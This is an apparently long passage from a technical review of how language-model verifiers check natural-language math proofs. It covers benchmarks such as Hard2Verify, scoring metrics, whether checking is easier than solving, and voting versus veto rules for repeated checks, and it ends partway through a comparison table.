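Such proofs are fairly common, at least when people write them. In user studies for *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps people check proofs written in ordinary language, experts reviewed 137 proofs and found 56 fully correct. Another 57 had at least one wrong step, and the remaining 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A checker that judged only the steps on the page would have accepted nearly a third of the faulty proofs.

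Missing cases are one kind of global fault. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent AI system for research mathematics, lists others: a definition changes between sections, a later section uses a result without meeting its assumptions, or the conclusion differs from what the problem asked. The system reviews the parts separately and then has a global verifier read the whole document as a single argument.

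*Grading the Graders* (2026) traces the problem to what a checking scheme assumes. A verifier might check the proof of every case but accept the list of cases without checking it. In the paper's own system, the language model under test stated the condition for the judge to check, and the judge sometimes carefully checked the wrong condition.

Pandit and colleagues marked the last step wrong when a proof as a whole left out a case. This is justified because the last step amounts to a claim that the theorem follows from the earlier steps, and it doesn't follow if a case such as zero is missing. The definition of a correct step therefore already covers the omission, as long as the verifier checks the claim that the proof is complete. To check it, the verifier needs the problem and all the earlier steps.

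Checking a step on its own can also hide an error that doesn't involve missing cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) gives an example from a solution to an IMO problem. An earlier result in the solution was that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative. A later lemma used this as if all the nonzero members of $S$ had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. Neither passage looks suspicious alone, and in a long proof they may be pages apart.

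A language model can first rewrite the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A verifier then checks one block at a time, alongside the exact statements of any earlier results that block uses. The rewriting is the weak point, because a model that misstates the proof may add an error or remove one without anyone noticing.

### Grading the whole proof

Competition judges usually read a whole solution and give it a mark. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) based a test of automatic graders on this practice in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 model-written solutions to 145 problems from six competitions, each marked by experts from 0 to 7. For every problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme from reference solutions, and the experts used it as a guide while giving credit for other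 valid approaches. When more than one expert marked a solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The marking scheme for one problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler form, 2 for finding two polynomials with a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for a lemma that turns this into a contradiction. A solution with a flawed lemma can get at most 5 of the 7 points. That is a sensible mark for a student who has done most of the work, even though the solution doesn't prove the theorem. In a purported proof of an open conjecture, the flawed lemma might contain the whole difficulty.

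Partial credit is more useful for choosing between imperfect attempts. ProofGrader, the best automatic grader that Ma and colleagues found, takes the median of five marks from OpenAI's o3, which is given the reference solution and the marking scheme. On ProofBench, its marks differed from the experts' marks by 0.93 points on average. In a separate test, it chose one of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and the experts gave its choices an average of 4.14. The choices of a correct-or-incorrect judge averaged 2.48, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A 0–7 grader without a marking scheme did much worse than ProofGrader, so some of the improvement came from the scheme.

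An unsolved problem has no reference solution or marking scheme. When o3 graded without them, its average single-pass error rose from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and it overrated the weakest proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. Even with a marking scheme, ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to solutions that imitated the expected structure but made false central claims, and sometimes mistook a fatal logical error for a minor gap.

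### How the methods compare

Reading a proof as a whole is a good way to notice a missing case or a proof of the wrong theorem, and a 0–7 mark records how far an attempt got. Step-level checking is better for finding one bad inference in a long, otherwise competent argument, and it locates the error for the writer. The direct comparisons so far mostly favour some form of local checking, but they are small and compare it with whole-proof verdicts or error-finding, not with 0–7 marks.

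Sun tested four procedures on 21 proofs for research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. A verifier got credit for an invalid proof only if it rejected the proof and found a faulty step. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Procedure | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
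| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent has to write out each step in more detail, with its sources, and accepts the proof only if it can do this for every step. It caught every invalid proof, one more than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did, but its total score was no higher. A difference of one proof is weak evidence that writing out the steps helps.

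Barkallah and colleagues used a larger sample, the 200 solutions that Pandit and colleagues had marked. They compared their block method with a single prompt that showed GPT-5.4 mini the whole solution and asked which steps were wrong. With eight runs combined, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method produced 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Judging each original step separately did worse than the block method, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution. So the results seem to depend on how the checker divides the proof and what it shows the model alongside each part. On 16 research-level proofs that referees had reviewed, one run of the block method found 66% of the errors and a direct reading found 54%, with similar false alarm rates.

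Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that models caught more errors when they concentrated on a few lines at a time, though the benefit varied between datasets. But breaking up the task doesn't always help. Ma and colleagues had models list the errors in a proof before marking it. This reduced the average marking error of the weaker o4-mini from 1.37 points to 1.25, but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

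The wording of the request may matter as much as the procedure. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when asked simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, judged all 21 proofs correctly in one reading. None of the four procedures in the table achieved this. Sun suspects that the model was trained on the problems, since they and the experts' comments on them were public.

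## How well language models find errors in proofs

To test a verifier, researchers collect proofs, have experts mark the errors, and compare the verifier's judgments with the experts'. The scoring method matters a lot because verifiers can miss real errors or report false ones, and most make one of these mistakes far more often than the other.

### Scoring a verifier

When Pandit and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, it accepted 98.43% of correct steps but rejected only 10.13% of faulty ones. It judged about 61% of all steps correctly, slightly more than the 58% it would have scored by accepting every step, since 58% of the steps in the test were correct.

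Researchers therefore combine the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) in ways that don't depend on how many steps are correct. *Balanced accuracy* is the ordinary average of the two, which gives Llama 54.3%. *Balanced F1* is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

Llama's balanced F1 is 2 × 98.43 × 10.13 / (98.43 + 10.13), or 18.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a verifier that misses most errors scores low even if it accepts nearly every correct step. A verifier that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0.

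Balanced F1 heavily penalizes verifiers with a large gap between their two rates. Tossing a coin would score 50 on average, far above Llama, even though Llama's verdicts contain slightly more information. The two rates are therefore worth considering alongside the combined score.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 80 problems set by ten recent competitions. Almost half came from the IMO shortlists for 2023 and 2024, and another 12 came from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, each wrote one solution to every problem. The researchers discarded unsuitable responses, such as those with a few very long steps, and kept 200. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended problems, so a verifier gains little from knowing the final answer.

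The models made the errors themselves, whereas some earlier tests planted errors in correct solutions. A team of 52 annotators with access to the official solutions labelled the 1,860 steps. Thirty-five of the annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63.

The researchers gave 29 verifiers three tasks:

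- **Steps:** judge whether each step is correct.
- **Whole solutions:** judge whether the solution is correct, which requires every step to be. The verdict comes from the step judgments, so marking any step wrong rejects the solution.
- **First error:** name the first wrong step, or report that there is none.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, whole solutions | Balanced F1, first error |
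|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The verifiers accept correct steps at similar rates, but differ a lot in how many wrong steps they reject. Weak verifiers fail because they accept almost everything. The two shortlist errors described earlier, which Seed-OSS-36B accepted, are typical of this failure.

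The whole-solution scores are higher because a flawed solution contains about five wrong steps on average, and flagging any one of them is enough to reject it. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and accepted 36 of the 42 correct ones. But a verifier gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it flags is correct. The published scores imply that the first step GPT-5 marked wrong was the actual first error in only 107 of the 158 flawed solutions.

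GPT-5's acceptance of a solution was much better evidence that the solution was correct than Llama's was. Of the 46 solutions that GPT-5 accepted, 36 (78%) were correct. Llama accepted 173, of which 41 (24%) were correct, hardly more than the 21% in the whole set.

Process reward models did especially badly. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the older test of finding the first error, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and it found the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. ProcessBench draws partly on school mathematics, only about a tenth of its questions are open-ended, and weaker models wrote its solutions. Hard2Verify differs in all these ways, so the drop doesn't show which matters most.

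Pandit and colleagues describe the PRM's score of 37.3 as well below random guessing, which they take to mean 50% on both correct and flawed solutions. That baseline is too high, because someone choosing at random among nine steps and "no error" would be right about a tenth of the time. The PRM therefore did much better than chance, though still poorly.

A verifier's score also depends on how it is prompted. When the researchers worked out the first error from each model's step labels instead of asking for it directly, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They suspect that labelling every step makes a model examine the proof more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

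### Newer models on contest proofs

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, repeated the step task with newer models. Using the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, practically the same as GPT-5. Their own prompt asks for a list of specific defects, each with a severity rating, and with it the scores were:

| Verifier | Balanced F1, steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
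| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

Gemini 3.1 scored lower than Gemini 2.5, which scored 83.1, but the drop may come from a change of prompt or from sampling error. The new prompt includes an instruction to leave out vague objections, which probably makes models report fewer errors. The open model gpt-oss-120b, tested with both prompts, scored about five points lower with the new one. The sampling error for a single model is usually between 3 and 7 points. Claude Sonnet improved by about 11 points between versions 4 and 4.6, even though the new prompt seems less favourable. Opus 4.6 still missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

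In IMO-GradingBench, another contest benchmark, the verifier grades each solution instead of labeling its steps. Luong and colleagues built it from 1,000 solutions that Google's internal models wrote to 30 olympiad-level problems. Human experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution, the verifier has to sort each one into one of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best in 2025, with 54.0%. A version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 50.2%, although its marks were closest to the experts' on average.

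Grading an almost correct proof is particularly hard. *Hyperagents* (2026) examines a grader built by Luong and colleagues and finds that it labeled 98 almost correct solutions as correct and 27 as incorrect. An AI system then rewrote the grader's code without human help. The new version labeled 70 of the almost correct solutions as correct and was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall, but the share of fully correct solutions it recognized fell by 6 percentage points.

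In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models only whether each proof was correct. They combined IMO-GradingBench with ProofBench and one other collection of marked proofs, and counted proofs marked out of 7 as correct only if they had full marks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54.0% from 2025, because choosing between two verdicts is much easier than choosing among four classes.

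GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points under a strict prompt that required a step-by-step check, because the model rejected many correct proofs. When models checked the same proof three times, the small ones were up to 25 percentage points less consistent than the large ones.

Naik and colleagues also read cases where verifiers had accepted flawed proofs, and found two common patterns. In some, the verifier repeated the faulty reasoning word for word and endorsed it. In others, it detected a gap, filled in the missing argument itself, and accepted the proof as though the author had written that argument. In one of their prompts, they make use of the second pattern by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

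### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Verifiers score lower on more advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams, all labelled by experts. To make the set difficult, the researchers had one model check each candidate proof several times and discarded the proofs on which its verdicts always agreed. A low score on this set therefore doesn't mean that a verifier would do as badly on an ordinary batch of proofs.

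The benchmark has two scores. The "rough" score depends only on the verifier's verdict, as in most tests. The stricter score also requires the verifier's explanation to match the experts' analysis. Another language model compares the two, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for a reason that matched the experts'. Requiring a matching reason lowered its balanced F1 from 76.0 to 64.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score under this stricter rule, 65.1, but the difference is too small to count as a real lead. Across the eleven models tested, the stricter rule lowered the true negative rate by an average of 12.3 points.

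Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient. It accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, even by the rough score. GPT-5.5 was often too strict as well as too lenient. In one analysis, it accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In 94 of those 95 cases, it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. So Hard2Verify's main finding, that verifiers are too lenient, doesn't describe every strong model of 2026.

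Training a model specifically to check proofs helped a lot. The researchers started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly small open model, and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. On 94 proofs held out from training, the model scored a rough balanced F1 of 82.1 when eight of its checks were combined, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The model may have seen the problems before, though, so it isn't clear how far this advantage would carry over to unfamiliar mathematics.

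### What the benchmarks can't show

All these scores depend on the experts' labels being correct, but experts sometimes disagree. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, two judges gave different verdicts on about one proof in ten, and finer marking scales leave more room for disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025 and had two experts mark each of the 48 resulting proofs out of 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within a point of each other on 85%.

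The measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large differences much more than small ones. The experts scored 0.76 with each other, so a fair target for a model on this test is around that score, not 1. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. The set is small, though, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

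If disagreement of this kind makes step labels wrong at random, it probably does not explain why GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 on Hard2Verify. With 5% of the labels wrong, a flawless verifier would still score about 95, and around 14% would have to be wrong to bring it down to 85. That seems unlikely after three rounds of review, so GPT-5.4 probably still makes many real mistakes. A systematic difference over how much justification a step needs could still explain the result, because reviewers working from the same guidelines would not remove it.

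Contest problems are also an imperfect stand-in for research because they have short solutions that use well-known methods, while a research paper can depend on dozens of definitions and on results from other papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later announced an error, with 109 errors in all. One author reported that a lemma's proof was wrong, that this affected the main result, and that nobody knew whether the result was true. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors in eight runs, whether it checked block by block or directly. It had missed about 10% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify.

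The true gap may be larger, because a verifier got credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection was mistaken, and the test includes only errors that somebody eventually found. The test also can't measure false alarms properly, because an objection that matches no announced correction might still be right.

The same researchers' smaller test uses proofs from a project called First Proof and includes referee reports that explain each error. But they kept only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Only three of those were correct, far too few to estimate how often a verifier would reject a correct research proof.

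The last problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training. Luong and colleagues warn that this will happen to their benchmark now that it is public, and the same is true of Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify's open-ended questions stop a model from relying on a memorized final answer, but a model could still have memorized the official proof and use it as a reference. Newer models could also have trained on the error labels. A high score would then overstate how well the model can check a proof of something nobody has proved before.

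Models that can search the web could find the answers during the test. When Barkallah and colleagues let GPT-5.5 search while checking the First Proof solutions, they blocked the project's website and the code-sharing site GitHub, then reviewed the list of pages the model had visited.

### Models judging their own proofs

A model that checks its own work might miss errors for the same reasons it made them. Hard2Verify can be used to test this because the three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers.

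GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. The difference was considerable for Gemini, which accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly everything, whoever had written it.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's, so Gemini's low rate on its own work must be at least partly because its errors are hard to see. To show that Gemini also has a blind spot for its own errors, one would need to show that it misses errors in its work that an equally good verifier finds.

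All three verifiers found errors most easily in the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, which was also the weakest of the three models that wrote proofs, with only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely correct. Pandit and colleagues note that this fits earlier research in which weaker models' mistakes were more obvious. If the pattern continues, a verifier that works well on today's proofs will miss more errors as the generators improve.

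### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking a proof seems to take less ability than finding one, because the checker has the whole argument to read and can reject it by finding a single false step. If this holds for language models, a verifier could be weaker than the generator it supervises.

For each problem, Pandit and colleagues calculated what share of a model's steps were correct and what share of all those steps the model later judged correctly. The second share was higher on all but a few problems. This makes them optimistic that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

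The comparison between checking and solving is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verifier can match the writer's score without reading the solution. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a verifier that accepts all ten judges six correctly, which equals the writer's score. If it then flags one real error and no correct steps, it scores seven and appears to be better at checking than the writer was at solving. A verifier outscores the writer whenever it flags more wrong steps than correct ones. Even Llama, which misses nine errors in ten, judged 61% of the benchmark's steps correctly, while the models that wrote them got 58% right. GPT-5 judged about 88% correctly across the whole benchmark, which is a more convincing margin.

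*AdvancedMathBench* tested models on 31 doctoral-level problems, both at writing proofs and at checking other proofs. It offers a better comparison because its stricter score requires the right reason for rejecting a proof, which is hard to guess.

| Model | Valid proofs written | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 62% | 64% | 53% |
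| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 47% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 41% | 99% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 58% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 96% |

The models in the table that were weaker at writing proofs could often explain what was wrong with a proof of a problem they would probably have failed to solve. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate of well-explained rejections was more than five times the rate of successful proofs. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two rates were about equal. The researchers chose these proofs because they were hard to judge, so checking might have looked easier on ordinary proofs.

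The ability to check proofs still depends on the ability to solve problems. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between writing valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones was 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). Pandit and colleagues also found that their verifiers' ranking roughly followed mathematical ability, and they suggest that verification may require a basic level of solving skill. The correlation between writing valid proofs and overall balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the best writers, most of all GPT-5.5, rejected too many valid proofs.

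A model can overlook errors of a kind it rarely makes itself. In *AdvancedMathBench*, only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, as their main fault. But GPT-5.5 overlooked 25 structural errors when it checked other models' proofs.

In tests by Naik and colleagues, small open models came within about 10 points of the best large ones in balanced accuracy. Using 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b found all but a few of the 140 errors in a test collection, although it found no more than 108 with any single prompt. It therefore seems to have much of the necessary mathematical ability but doesn't apply it reliably. However, the researchers had tuned the prompts on those same 140 proofs, and with individual prompts the model rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

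A model can often find errors in a proof that it couldn't have written, at least in contest and university mathematics. To approve a correct proof, however, the checker has to rule out an error in every step, and there is less evidence that a weak model is good enough for this. The weakest models in these tests approved nearly all the correct proofs, but mainly because they approved nearly every proof.

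## Whether more computation makes a verifier more reliable

A language model can use more computation to check a proof by reasoning for longer before giving a verdict (sequential scaling) or by checking the proof several times from scratch and combining the verdicts (parallel scaling). Longer reasoning clearly helps. Whether repeated checks help depends mostly on the rule for combining the verdicts.

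### Longer reasoning and repeated checks

Pandit and colleagues tried both on the step-marking task of Hard2Verify. They varied the length of the reasoning by running models at low, medium and high effort settings. Between the low and high settings, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3%, or about nine points.

Pandit and colleagues then tested whether many short checks could replace one long one. They collected 32 low-effort checks of each solution by gpt-oss-20B, drew groups of 4 to 16 from them, and took a majority vote on each step within each group. The votes scored about the same as a single short check and far below a single long one. They suggest that verification is a sequential task in which a model needs time to think about each step, and that several "rushed" judgments cannot replace that time.

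That may be part of the reason, but majority voting could have produced this result by itself.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Suppose that one check has a 40% chance of noticing the error in a flawed proof, and that separate checks are independent. A majority of nine rejects the proof only if at least five notice the error, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{9-k} \approx 0.27$$

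If each check independently misses an error 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine checks is less likely to catch it than a single check. If one report is enough to reject the proof, eight checks miss the error only when all eight overlook it, with probability $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to a sound proof 3% of the time, the probability that at least one of eight does so is $1 - 0.97^8$, or about 22%.

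| Rule for rejecting | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check reports an error | 40% | 3% |
| At least five of nine do | 27% | almost none |
| At least one of eight does | 98% | 22% |
| At least two of eight do | 89% | 2% |

A majority vote strengthens whichever verdict was already more likely. Taking the majority of nine votes raises an 80% chance of noticing an obvious error to 98% and lowers a 20% chance of noticing a subtle one to 2%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, the average would be 50% before and after voting, so a flat line like the one in Hard2Verify doesn't show that the extra checks contained no information.

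Huang and colleagues compared the rules directly on 300 of the marked proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Majority voting barely changed the score however many checks they ran. Rejecting a proof if any check reported an error, which they call *pessimistic verification*, kept improving the score as they ran more checks. With GPT-5-mini, pessimistic verification also improved the score more per token than longer reasoning did, the reverse of the ranking in Hard2Verify.

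A veto suits a search for proofs better than the grading of a single submission. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for olympiad proofs and accepts one only if all 16 judgments approve it, eight from each of two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. A false acceptance would end the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection only requires another attempt. A 22% chance of wrongful rejection would matter more to someone who has submitted a single proof.

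### Checks that share their mistakes

In the table, requiring two reports out of eight looks like an excellent compromise. It does less well in practice because the checks aren't independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$ but never exceeds it.

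*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges on a general labelling task, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. A correlation of 0.53 implies that even an unlimited panel from one family would be worth fewer than two votes.

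Neither study used proofs, and the formula describes averaging rather than vetoes, but vetoes have a similar problem. Suppose a model never detects 20% of errors and detects each of the others half the time. One check catches 40% of all errors, as in the table, but eight checks catch only about 80% rather than 98%, and even a thousand checks would catch no more than 80%.

In the test by Barkallah and colleagues on refereed research proofs, repeating the direct reading found almost no errors that the first run had missed, even though an error counted as found if any run reported it. Repeating the block method found only about one more error out of 24.

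*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure on contest problems. GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 critically flawed proofs of two hard USAMO problems, all written by the weaker gpt-oss-120B. Neither taking the majority of five judgments nor providing a reference solution fixed this.

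Using different models should reduce the overlap in errors, but it also brings in weaker judges. When Mahdavi and colleagues chose among proofs by averaging several models' scores, the average generally did no better than the best single model.

### Checking smaller pieces

A model can also look at something different in each check. Huang and colleagues tested three ways of organizing pessimistic verification:

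- **Simple:** the model checks the whole proof $n$ times.
- **Vertical:** a program cuts the proof into chunks of at most $k$ lines, and the model checks each chunk once with the whole proof available as context.
- **Progressive:** the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. With $n$ rounds this takes at most $2^n - 1$ checks. The process stops for any proof in which a round finds an error, and a minimum chunk size keeps the pieces from becoming too small.

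The progressive version was the most efficient because it rejects obviously bad proofs early and checks only the rest closely. On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, three rounds raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (inferred from the published scores) to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

If the seven checks had raised false alarms independently, each at the original 8% rate, only about 55% of correct proofs would have passed all seven. False alarms seem to overlap too, so letting any one check veto a proof rejects fewer correct proofs than this calculation suggests.

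Huang and colleagues also measured costs. In their figures, input tokens count for less than output tokens because they are cheaper.

| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 78 | 2,976 | 6 s | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini, twelve whole-proof checks | 87 | 35,676 | 79 s | $0.071 |
| GPT-5-mini, three progressive rounds | 85 | 7,147 | 15 s | $0.014 |
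| Qwen3-30B, one check | 52 | 3,089 | 13 s | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B, twelve whole-proof checks | 77 | 40,667 | 127 s | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B, three progressive rounds | 79 | 11,680 | 31 s | $0.005 |

These sums are small for one proof but not for a search through many candidates. DeepSeek's systems run 64 checks on each candidate, and Huang and colleagues estimate that a single olympiad problem can take thousands of calls to the model.

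They also reviewed a sample of the rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes. Of 20 rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the original graders had missed, nine concerned minor faults, and two were nonsense. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B, 18 were nonsense. The samples are small and the reviewers were judging their own method, but the benchmark probably overstates how often strong verifiers wrongly reject proofs, though the weaker Qwen3-30B does reject correct ones.

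In a further test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a proof, checked it and revised it in a loop until the check passed. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, the model scored 13 points out of 42 without the loop, 17 with twelve simple checks per round, and 22 with progressive checking. Token use rose from 129,000 without the loop to 1.31 million with simple checks and 985,000 with progressive checking. Most of the gain came from one problem, which went from 0 to 7 points, while the score on another fell from 6 to 4. With only one graded attempt per method, the difference between 17 and 22 is weak evidence that progressive checking works better. On MathArena's Apex set of twelve harder final-answer problems, with three trials per method, accuracy again rose with each round of revision, although the loop sometimes made a correct solution incorrect.

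### False alarms in long proofs

Checking a proof in smaller pieces adds to the build-up of false alarms described earlier. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, again assuming independent errors, it would reject $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of sound 50-step proofs.

To reject fewer than 10% of sound 50-step proofs, a verifier that checks each step once would have to object to no more than about 0.2% of correct steps. Checking each step eight times and rejecting the proof on any objection would make wrongful rejections much more common, since a sound proof would have to pass 400 checks.

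Mahdavi and colleagues found a loss of this kind with gpt-oss-120B on 429 contest proofs. When the model judged whole proofs, it accepted 78.5% of the correct ones. When it divided each proof into steps, judged them separately and required every step to pass, it accepted 36.4%. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but overall accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. Wrongly rejecting just under 10% of correct steps would be enough to reduce the acceptance rate for correct ten-step proofs to 36%.

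One way to reduce false alarms is to check each objection before acting on it. If a second check dismissed nine out of ten false alarms, their rate would fall from 2% to 0.2% per step, and the verifier would reject about 10% of sound 50-step proofs instead of 64%. This works only if the second check rarely dismisses a real error.

### Stricter verdicts and better ones

A verifier can catch more errors without extra computation just by being stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B judge 204 proofs using two differently worded prompts. With one, it accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the other, which demanded rigorous justification of every step, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of those it accepted were correct. The model used around 16,000 tokens per judgment with either prompt.

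More training can have a similar effect. The same researchers trained Qwen3-30B on human-marked proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. On the 204 proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. To see whether the model had learned to judge the mathematics, they also tested it on solutions to final-answer problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem. Here the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, within the noise, while the share of right-answer solutions that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. They suspect that it had learned to notice missing justifications and other features of style. (Some of the rejected solutions may have had right answers and bad reasoning, so this isn't conclusive.)

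Superficial cues can help predict whether a proof is correct. On the test portion of the Open Proof Corpus, a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes judged proofs correctly 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule did this well because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often divided their work with dashes.

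*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* makes the same distinction about voting. Changing the number of votes needed for rejection reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while taking more votes improves the result only up to a point. The paper's alternative, OSVerify, uses a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the solution as a whole and then in progressively smaller parts, listing everything that might be wrong. The validator classifies each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or substantial. It does this several times for each error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator classifies any one error as substantial often enough.

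The comparison fixes the share of valid solutions that a method may reject, here at 5%, and asks how many invalid ones it catches. With gpt-oss-120B the results were:

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
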